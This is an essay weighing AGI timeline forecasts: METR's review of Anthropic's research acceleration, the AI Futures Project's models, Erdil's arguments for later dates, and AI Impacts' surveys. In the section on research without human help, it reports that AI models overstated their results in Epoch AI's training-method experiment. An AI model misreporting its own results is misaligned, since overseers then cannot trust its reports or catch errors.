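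The main advantage over time horizons is that the choice of target changes the forecast date less. The group's full model puts the Automated Coder at 32x rather than 20x, which adds only three and a half months. At four months per doubling, the plausible time-horizon targets give dates that span 20 months.

Today's uplift is much harder to estimate. Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. That figure came from a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thought those results were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4x in April. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, the model gives spring 2029 if today's uplift is 1.2x and September 2027 if it is 4x.

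The growth rate came partly from the same staff surveys. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the amount above 1 doubled about every two months. The group lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually far above the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The growth rate is still roughly right if staff always exaggerate by the same proportion, but not if they had started to exaggerate more.

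Other evidence fits an uplift of around 2x, though each piece has weaknesses. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) fed that number into several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive. He assumed that the code was as good as before, line for line, and no more verbose, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) gives a lower estimate, putting the speedup of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at 1.4x at the start of 2026 and about 1.6x a few months later.

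In a survey on AI use, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, so the gain above 1x doubled in about seven months. They predicted only 2.5x for March 2027. At that slower rate, the gain would double every 20 months and the multiplier would reach 20x in 2033. These calculations show how much the model depends on uplift continuing to compound, which the respondents did not expect. Neither is a proper forecast of the Automated Coder, because the value of someone's work is not the same as coding speed.

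### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. According to METR's summary, translated into German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, they saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. According to extracts in thezvi, commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, METR also had staffing figures, records of how much code teams produced and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

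METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the rate went from about 15 points a year to about 29. When METR recalculated the ratio under other assumptions about how difficult the test questions are, it got values from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

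The scores of unreleased models made a large difference. Anthropic earlier published an estimate of 1.7x, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. The internal models released to staff since Claude Mythos make it hard to argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace, though thezvi concedes that one could argue this from the public models alone.

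METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. The estimate could be too high because the index concentrates on work that is easy to check, or too low because the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact and some growth rates rose further in the most recent data.

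METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but METR did not think these could explain why it had lasted. It guessed that AI was responsible for "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large part when it began in late 2025.

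Most of this help came from AI assisting human researchers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who summarized METR as finding that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". But METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

Infobae reports that METR treated the staff's estimate of a 12-fold productivity gain as very weak evidence, because they answered with little effort and because individual productivity is not the same as the company's pace. The conversion table above also suggests that the estimate is too high, because with a true 12-fold gain, AI alone would make progress 2.3 to 2.9 times as fast. That is well above METR's central estimate, though within its range.

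METR found no bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithms that seemed likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

The results also bear on a commitment by Anthropic. According to Rodriguez, the company plans to strengthen security and monitor its own AI development more closely by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In an August report, Anthropic said that its models had not reached that point. METR reviewed the report and concluded that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

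### From a 1.7x speedup to dates in 2027

Five days after METR's publication, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Their figure can be reconstructed from a pace of 1.9x, which is 0.9 above the old rate. 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, which gives about 1.7x. The same calculation with METR's wider range of 1.3x to 3x gives 1.24x to 2.6x.

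How much sooner a milestone arrives depends on whether the speedup keeps growing. The table shows how many years it would take, with the speedup, to reach a hypothetical milestone that is five years away at the old pace. "Extra speed" means the amount above 1, such as the 0.7 in 1.7x.

| AI-driven pace today | Pace stays the same | Extra speed doubles every year | Extra speed doubles every six months |
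|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24x | 4.0 years | 2.9 years | 2.1 years |
| 1.7x | 2.9 years | 2.0 years | 1.5 years |
| 2.6x | 1.9 years | 1.4 years | 1.1 years |

In one of its calculations, the AI Futures Project assumes that the AI-driven pace was only 1.2x in May 2026. The extra speed would then have grown from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling every 3.3 months. If it kept doubling at that rate, five years of progress would take about 13 months. However, a growth rate based on two points is unreliable, especially when the later one could be anywhere from 1.24x to 2.6x.

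The group's November forecasts, with a Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 and a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, draw on several methods:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's self-reported productivity exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
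| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming a software-only singularity | During 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The straight-line method shows most clearly what drives the near dates, because it assumes that progress gets no faster than it is now. It puts the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher between July and September 2027, eight to ten months after the forecast. At 1.9 times the old pace, those months would bring as much progress as about 15 to 19 months did before. The method therefore implies that AI would have reached the same point in the first half of 2028 even at the old pace. Since the acceleration moves the date by less than a year, most of the disagreement with later forecasts must be about how close AI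 already is.

The method that relies on staff's own reports gives the latest date, even though those reports are probably too optimistic. The authors think an exponential curve may understate how quickly productivity will grow. The method that uses the capabilities index gives December 2027 if staff reports of earlier gains are accurate, or July if AI contributed nothing meaningful until a year ago, because the recent rise would then have been steeper.

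The earliest date comes from the group's full model, which simulates many possible histories of AI progress. The group kept only the simulations that matched a 1.7x speedup in November 2026. In August, even Kokotajlo's version had put the chance of a speedup that large below 4%, so the forecast comes from a small and unusual set of simulations. In the typical simulation from this set, AI already matched a median human researcher's taste by September 2026. When the group also required a 1.2x speedup in May, the dates moved later.

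This filtering treats 1.7x as exact, but METR's estimate is very uncertain. When an uncertain measurement is far above what a forecaster expected, the truth is usually somewhere between the two. A fuller calculation would keep simulations with smaller speedups but give them less weight, which would move the February 2027 date later. The authors concluded that the milestone is likely at some point in 2027, which is already more cautious than the filtered result. They also warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main findings.

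Most of the other methods give the second half of 2027, but they are far from independent. Nearly all use METR's estimate, Anthropic's staff surveys or Anthropic's data on automation, so one misleading feature of Anthropic's data could shift several dates at once. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi accepts that the forecasts are moving in the right direction but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

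### Spending and catching up

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have pointed to spending as a possible cause of the acceleration. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI. A company growing that fast can hire more researchers, buy more data and run more experiments, so its models would improve faster even if AI did none of the research.

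This matters for forecasts because no company can increase its spending tenfold every year for long. A speedup caused by spending would fade as budget growth slowed, but one caused by a feedback loop might continue. Todd had also considered whether the earlier signs of acceleration came from an unusually large rise in Anthropic's training compute that the company could not sustain.

METR's data are strong evidence against that last explanation, but weaker evidence against spending in general. METR is most confident about the growth of training compute, and readers cannot see its reasoning for playing down hiring and data. Spending and help from AI also overlap as explanations. Running thousands of AI agents on research problems is expensive, so part of Anthropic's extra spending may be what METR counts as help from AI.

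Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. A company that has fallen behind can improve quickly until it catches up, because it can adopt methods that others have already worked out. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more impressive.

Other industry figures partly support this idea. OpenAI's models gained 16.4 points a year on the company's internal index, little more than half of Anthropic's recent rate. They should have improved faster if AI assistance had nearly doubled the pace of research everywhere. But Anthropic's earlier rate of 15 points a year does not look unusually low, since Epoch AI's index for the whole field rose by 14 points a year. The three indexes use different tests, so a gap of a few points between them may mean nothing.

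Even if the acceleration is limited to Anthropic, it still matters for when the first Superhuman AI Researcher arrives, because only one company has to build it. The objection that Anthropic is just catching up would be stronger if it had only now reached its rivals' level and were about to slow down. Rodriguez notes that three of the internal models in METR's data were better than any the public had seen. The next few models from Anthropic and OpenAI should help settle whether the cause is catching up or a feedback loop, since progress from catching up would slow at the frontier and progress from a feedback loop would not.

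### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say which findings depended on the redacted material.

METR's staff write in their summary that this forces the public to rely on their judgement far more than would be ideal. Even access to the full evidence would leave some doubt, because much of it allowed several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine them. The 80% figure is the hardest to check. Outsiders can compare the 1.9x with the scores of models Anthropic later releases, but they have no similar way to test how much of the increase came from AI.

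McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the exact causes would reveal commercially sensitive information and help other developers speed up, which would add to the risks that worry METR. He also said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast its AI was progressing.

Critics have also questioned METR's independence. According to KSL, METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports the concern that an organisation which needs a company's cooperation may be a weak check on it. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and evidence of rapid progress could appeal to investors. But METR's finding that Anthropic had understated its acceleration in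 August was inconvenient for the company, given its commitment to stronger safeguards.

People on both sides of the argument want more data. According to Mother Jones, one sceptic of a rapid acceleration said METR's public report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and believes Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold, called for much more and much better concrete evidence.

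### Research without human help

Besides making human researchers faster, a Superhuman AI Researcher has to choose the questions, invent the methods and recognize when a result is wrong. Two experiments in 2026 directly tested parts of this work, and the AIs did badly in both.

In October 2026 Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether AI models could invent a training method. The researchers chose a recent human-developed method that the models had not seen, and measured how much of its improvement the models could match with a method of their own. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker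 evidence of an ability to invent one.

Kirgis and colleagues had run a broader test in July, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

These experiments do not contradict METR's estimate. METR found that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and an assistant that writes code and runs experiments well can save a lot of time without having good ideas of its own. The experiments were also small, with one training method in the first and two questions in the second, and they tested weaker models than Anthropic was using internally by October.

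Research taste may be improving quickly too. In August the AI Futures Project cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging research ideas on tasks with checkable answers. The group's straight-line forecast extrapolates this particular ability. It is uncertain whether the ability carries over to questions without checkable answers, and Kirgis and colleagues' result suggests that in July it did not do so well.

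The experiments cast more doubt on the claim that AI would go from a 1.7x speedup to a Superhuman AI Researcher within a year. While people direct the work, they can discard a poor idea or a false claim of success before it does much harm. A company that relied on AI alone would lose that protection, and errors like the overstated results in Epoch AI's experiment would then go into the next model.

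## Why do other forecasters expect AGI in the 2030s or later?

Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who used to work at Epoch AI, has made one of the most detailed cases for later dates. His median date for full automation is 2040. In November 2026 he discussed his case with Daniel Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. They disagreed mainly about the chance of an *intelligence explosion* happening before 2029, meaning that AI speeds up its own development so much that it becomes more competent than any human expert. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's estimate of that chance as about 20% and Kokotajlo's as above 50%.

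Erdil gives a 50% chance to full automation by 2040 and a 20% chance to an explosion before 2029. If such an explosion would bring full automation well before 2040, it accounts for 20 of those 50 percentage points, leaving 30 for the other 80% of cases. So if 2029 arrives without an explosion, his chance of full automation by 2040 should fall to 30/80, or about 38%, and his median should move past 2040.

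Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that their probabilities are not hugely different, and events before 2029 will be only weak evidence of who was right. A reader who trusts the two forecasts equally today, and takes Kokotajlo's figure as 50%, should put about 62% on Erdil's forecast being the better one if no explosion happens by then, and about 71% on Kokotajlo's if one does.

### Erdil's doubts about the feedback loop

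Erdil told Patel that the biggest disagreement is over a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps speeding up research on a fixed stock of chips. He gives this a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years. He presents most of his reasons in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, April 2025). He argues that a researcher's job involves much more than writing code and interpreting results, so it may be no easier to automate than other computer work. He adds that a vast increase in thinking would soon be limited by a fixed supply of chips and data for experiments. Many important software improvements seem to work only in very large training runs, so researchers cannot find them through small experiments.

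Erdil wrote that these arguments were not very strong, and that if they failed, a software-only singularity would be about as likely as not. At the time he gave a 10% chance that, for at least a few months in the next decade, software progress would speed up tenfold while the stock of chips no more than doubled. His new estimate is roughly three to seven times as high per year, although he did not define the two events identically. He also now expects remote work to be automated earlier. In *AI Timelines*, a November 2023 discussion, his median for AI that could automate 99% of remote jobs was 40 years away, compared with 13 years for Ajeya Cotra and four for Kokotajlo. By April 2025 he expected full automation of remote work in about 20 years.

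For 2027, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and robots that do simple physical tasks such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. These are bold predictions, since some games take a person more than a hundred hours and require remembering much earlier events. If AI falls short, that will count against both men, because Kokotajlo expects even more from 2027. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research that year, though he allows for 2028 or 2029.

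Other forecasters share some of Erdil's reasons and add their own. AI's missing abilities, the difficulty of open-ended work and limits on computing power are reasons to expect AGI itself to arrive later. Slow adoption would delay only AGI's effects, so someone who expects slow adoption could still expect AGI in 2027.

### Learning on the job

People keep getting better at a new job for months, but language models do not learn this way. Each conversation starts from the same trained model, and whatever the model worked out in an earlier one is lost unless someone or the model itself saved notes.

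AI companies partly make up for this by training models in particular skills beforehand. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, described a supply chain of firms that build practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He thought this approach had no future if AI was close to learning as people do. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had said on Patel's podcast that October that AGI was still a decade away. In November Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said on the podcast that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

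Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, also allows for a long delay. In *My AI Opinions* he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He considers the later dates possible partly because AI may need a kind of lasting memory that written notes cannot replace.

By November 2026 Patel had changed his mind and expected superintelligence by 2030, but he did not think that AI had learned to learn like a person. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still considers AI worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, but it cannot replace his video editor. He argues that AI can automate AI research without learning like a person, and that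 the automated researchers will then make AI more generally capable. He imagines them making as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6. Kokotajlo similarly told Patel that weaknesses such as AI's need for so much training data would "melt away" as progress accelerated.

This reply works only if AI can do research without the missing ability. Human researchers develop research taste over years, partly from their own failed experiments. If AI has to learn the same way before it can run research alone, people will have to solve the problem first. But an AI could read the records of every experiment its company has run, which no human researcher has time to do.

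Erdil's prediction about video games could provide some evidence, but an AI that needs thousands of attempts to beat an unfamiliar game would fulfil it without having much of the missing ability. Patel suggests measuring general learning by how fast an AI masters a game it has never seen. An AI that does so in about the time a person needs would have much of that ability.

### Tasks with checkable answers

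AI improves fastest at work that a computer can check. A company can have a model attempt a problem thousands of times and reward the attempts that pass, but no automatic check exists for a business strategy or a new research direction. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these two kinds of task. They cite the test described earlier, in which expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents had written. They also point out that most evaluations of AI's ability to improve itself use tasks with easily checked answers. Those evaluations could therefore show rapid progress even if AI still couldn't do the rest of a researcher's job.

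AI can improve quickly when answers are checkable, as it has in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls that in 2024 models could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. In 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is still very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics.

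Patel answers that AI solved the Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either of those things. He thinks the missing skills matter even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, and a proof is often valuable mainly for the ideas it leads to. AI companies mostly want a method that makes a model better, whether or not anyone can explain why it works. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas has told him that people could have invented it two years earlier from existing ideas. An AI that tried many combinations of known ideas might find others like it.

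Paul Christiano, who helped invent training AI on human feedback, also expects AI research to follow mathematics. In Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he therefore predicts much faster gains in ability within the next year or two.

Cindy Wu, whose objection Patel discusses, thinks this skips the hardest step, which is defining a score that captures what researchers want and that a model cannot cheat. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as how accurately a model predicts text outside its training data or, much more ambitiously, whether an AI trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He also commissioned a study of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. The data improved mainly because researchers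 filtered it better and generated more of it artificially. Machine learning specialists can do both without being experts in other fields, so Patel thinks AI could take over that work as well.

His argument is strongest for training efficiency, because researchers can measure that exactly. It is weaker for skills such as managing a long project, since a model can get better at predicting text without getting much better at those skills. Epoch AI's October experiment is a problem for the argument even where measurement is easy, because the models did badly at inventing a training method whose results researchers could score numerically.

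### Are current methods enough?

In a March 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, connects this view with diminishing returns from hardware and a shortage of good training data. In 2024, François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmark, said that the industry's emphasis on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years.

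The results of 2026 weaken the case that these methods were nearing their limits. Methods near their limits would be unlikely to go from an Olympiad medal to a Millennium Prize problem in about a year. But the AAAI question was about scaling, and as Bengio and colleagues noted, much of the recent progress has come without larger training runs. The respondents may therefore have been right that scaling alone would not be enough, even if AGI arrives soon.

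Their answers also contain no date, so a researcher who expected someone to find the missing method in 2028 could have given the same answer as one who expected it in 2080. The survey is evidence that most of these researchers thought AGI needed new ideas, but much weaker evidence that they expected AGI to be decades away.

Gary Marcus's criticism depends less on whether AI keeps improving at its best tasks. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian article from January 2026, reports that he dismissed *AI 2027* as fiction. Success at mathematical proofs does not answer his later objection about reliability, because a mathematician can discard many failed proofs and keep the one that works, while a company cannot discard payments it has sent to the wrong account. The Antena 3 summary also quotes Malcolm Murray, an AI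 risk management expert, as saying that many people had moved their AGI forecasts later during 2025 as they realised how uneven AI's abilities were.

### Chips, power and money

Computing power for AI cannot keep growing at its recent rate forever, because each increase takes more chips, electricity and money than the last. Erdil tried to estimate when money would become the limit. He estimated that the world pays about $20 trillion a year for work that people could do remotely, which he treated as the revenue the AI industry would earn if it automated all that work. In 2024, companies spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's data-centre chips. If that spending doubled every year, it would reach $20 trillion in between seven and eight years.

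Erdil expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies. Their revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, but adjusted for inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. In his preferred curve for AI, the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling, so each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. The AI Futures Project assumes the opposite, that doublings of the time horizon get shorter. The table shows the effect of different rates of slowdown if the first doubling takes a year.

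| Fall in growth rate with each doubling | Time from $100 billion to $20 trillion |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6 years |
| 10% | 11 years |
| 20% | 18 years |
| 30% | 33 years |

A slowdown of 10% per doubling adds only three or four years, although Erdil wrote that any slowdown would support a date decades away. The revenue growth Todd reported at Anthropic and OpenAI was still much faster than one doubling a year. Revenue also lags behind ability, because an AI that could do all remote work would exist for some time before customers were paying $20 trillion a year for it.

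Erdil's other calculation compares chips with brains. He put the total computing power of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 at 4 × 10²¹ operations per second, and that of a human brain, very roughly, at 10¹⁵. By those figures, all the chips together matched about four million brains. He expects AI to need at least as much computing power as the people it replaces, at first. Computers' advantage over people shrinks on tasks closer to what human brains evolved to do. They are billions of times faster at arithmetic, but Erdil put their advantage at about a thousandfold for translation and less than tenfold for multi-step online research.

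If he is right, AI could not take over all remote work until the world had far more chips. But the shortage of chips would not prevent AI from automating AI research, since even four million brains' worth of computing power is a lot compared with an AI company's research staff. The calculation therefore supports a late date for full automation much better than a late date for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

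Research agents are already expensive to run, though. According to Patel, the 10% of OpenAI's researchers who use AI most went from about $1,000 of agent use a day to over $7,000 during the summer of 2026. At that rate, 250 working days would cost over $1.75 million per researcher. The chips running those agents are also unavailable for experiments.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. He calculates that the feedback loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He also wrote that there was no sign of acceleration, but that was in September, before METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. METR's finding undermines that statement but does not refute his argument, because even a weak loop can produce a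 temporary speedup.

The timing of any limit matters as much as its size. *My AI Opinions* puts a worldwide shortage of computing power at about 2028. In the earlier calculation with a four-month doubling time, AI reached an 80% time horizon of one work-year in early 2029. If a shortage at the start of 2028 stretched the doubling time to nine months, that date would move to about August 2030. But if the target were one work-month, AI would reach it around the end of 2027, before the shortage began. Forecasters who think AI is already close to automating research can therefore accept that growth will slow without changing their dates.

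### Slow adoption

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how soon society feels the effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They see such obstacles as problems to work on, and ask whether better computer simulations and reformed regulators could shorten the trials.

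*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) distinguishes between AI methods, the applications people build with them and the adoption of those applications. Each moves at its own speed, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative economic effects to take decades. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said this was still the right way to think about AI unless something like recursive self-improvement caused a sudden break. Even then, he argued, no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

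Forecasters who expect AGI sooner mostly dispute how long adoption would take, since a capable enough AI might help deploy itself. But *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that many of the barriers are structural and that better AI will not remove them as easily as people assume.

Alexander defines the *diffusion gap* as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. In *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 25% chance that the gap will be under three years and a 50% chance that it will be under ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread after they became invaluable for most jobs, but AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way. Adding ten years to his median AGI date of 2034 gives a rough date of 2044 for AI doing half of all knowledge work.

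Slow adoption could also delay AGI itself, because AI companies need revenue, or investors who expect it, to pay for more chips. If customers take longer than expected to find uses for AI, companies may run short of money for larger data centres. This would delay AGI more if it is still five or ten years away than if it is due in 2027, because companies already have the chips they use for research today.

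## What do surveys of AI experts show?

Unlike Erdil, Kokotajlo and Patel, most AI researchers don't spend much of their working lives on when AGI will arrive, and surveys are the main way to find out what they expect. In AI Impacts' latest survey, researchers' combined answers give a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts gave 2050 for a milestone that is easier in most respects. Both dates are far later than 2027, but neither is firm, because rewording the question can move the answer by decades.

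### Who answers

AI Impacts tries to contact everyone who published at leading AI venues in the previous year. It used two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and has used five conferences and a journal since 2023. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in her *FAQ* on the method that the invitation mentions only the future of AI progress, so that it doesn't especially attract people with strong views about AI risk. AI Impacts also pays respondents, sends many reminders, and tests its questions on people who think aloud as they answer.

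In the 2023 survey, 15% of those invited took part. Portfolio reports that for the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys suggesting that about 10% is normal for a mailing list of this size.

A low response rate distorts the result only if the people who reply expect something different from those who don't. AI Impacts found one such difference in 2023. Researchers who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invited researcher, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. Correcting for this would make the combined forecast less than two years earlier, whatever share of the invited researchers studied in Asia.

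### From three answers to one date

Half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.

AI Impacts then fits a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This is a lopsided curve with two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ, and AI Impacts picks the values that make this sum as small as possible:

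Σ (pᵢ − F(tᵢ; k, θ))²

Here tᵢ and pᵢ are the respondent's three periods and probabilities, and F is the curve's probability of arrival within a given period. For example, in 2023 the median answers from respondents who supplied years were 5, 20 and 50 years. A curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 years gives probabilities of 10%, 50% and 88% for those periods, close to the 10%, 50% and 90% in the question.

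A curve with only two adjustable parameters cannot pass through every set of three points. Adamczewski found that one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, while the curve fitted to that person's answers gave 99.98%. But the combined result hardly changed when he used more flexible curves that pass through all three points.

AI Impacts combines the curves by averaging everyone's probabilities for each year. The published date is the year when that average reaches 50%. Averaging the years instead would not work, because a few people give enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, while the median was 20.

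### The dates since 2016

The table gives the combined dates from all four surveys. The respondent counts come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the 2024 dates come from Portfolio. FAOL stands for full automation of labor.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | Years away | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | After 2120 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 or 38 | 2164 |
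| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

AI Impacts first published 2059 as the 2022 survey's forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), then revised it to 2060 after changing its code and data cleaning. Either way, the date researchers expected barely changed between 2016 and 2022, so HLMI came closer mostly because six years had passed.

Between 2022 and 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the forecast date for AI that can do every task moved 13 years earlier. AI Impacts had also surveyed researchers from four more publication venues, but it found that this had no notable effect on opinion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Most researchers have little to go on when they are asked about every task at once,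 so news about AI may affect those answers more.

The combined forecasts from 2023 are also not fully consistent. The date for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was 27 years away, or about 2050. That is three years after the date for machines that do every task better than people, even though mathematicians sometimes solve such problems. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves.

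### Why do tasks and occupations give different dates?

The forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL) was 56 years later than the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the 2024 survey, and more than a century later in the 2022 survey. The two dates should be closer, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Differences between the respondents are unlikely to explain the gap, because AI Impacts assigns the two questions at random.

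AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* discusses several possible causes:

- Before the FAOL question, respondents date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation that they expect to be among the last. Thinking about hard cases may make full automation seem further away. The most common type of occupation they named was computer and mathematical work.
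- Some people may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".
- Some may answer the FAOL question with the date when employers will have adopted the machines, even though the instructions tell them to consider only what is feasible.
- Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that no major disruption holds back science.

Expected disruption is unlikely to explain much of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. In Adamczewski's figures for 2023, the chance of FAOL reaches 20% in 2051, when the chance of HLMI is already slightly above 50%. If the two milestones were the same and only disruption separated the answers, respondents would have to expect about a 60% chance that a disruption will have prevented automation by then, and few of them can have expected that.

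The later date, for FAOL, gets much less attention. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

People also give earlier dates when asked for the year when HLMI will reach a given probability than when asked for its probability by a given year. In 2023, the combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI was about 2040 among people asked for years and about 2057 among those asked for probabilities. AI Impacts gives both groups equal weight, which produced its published date of 2047.

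The raw answers show the same pattern. The median answer from respondents who gave years was 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI, while the median answers from those who gave probabilities were only a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40.

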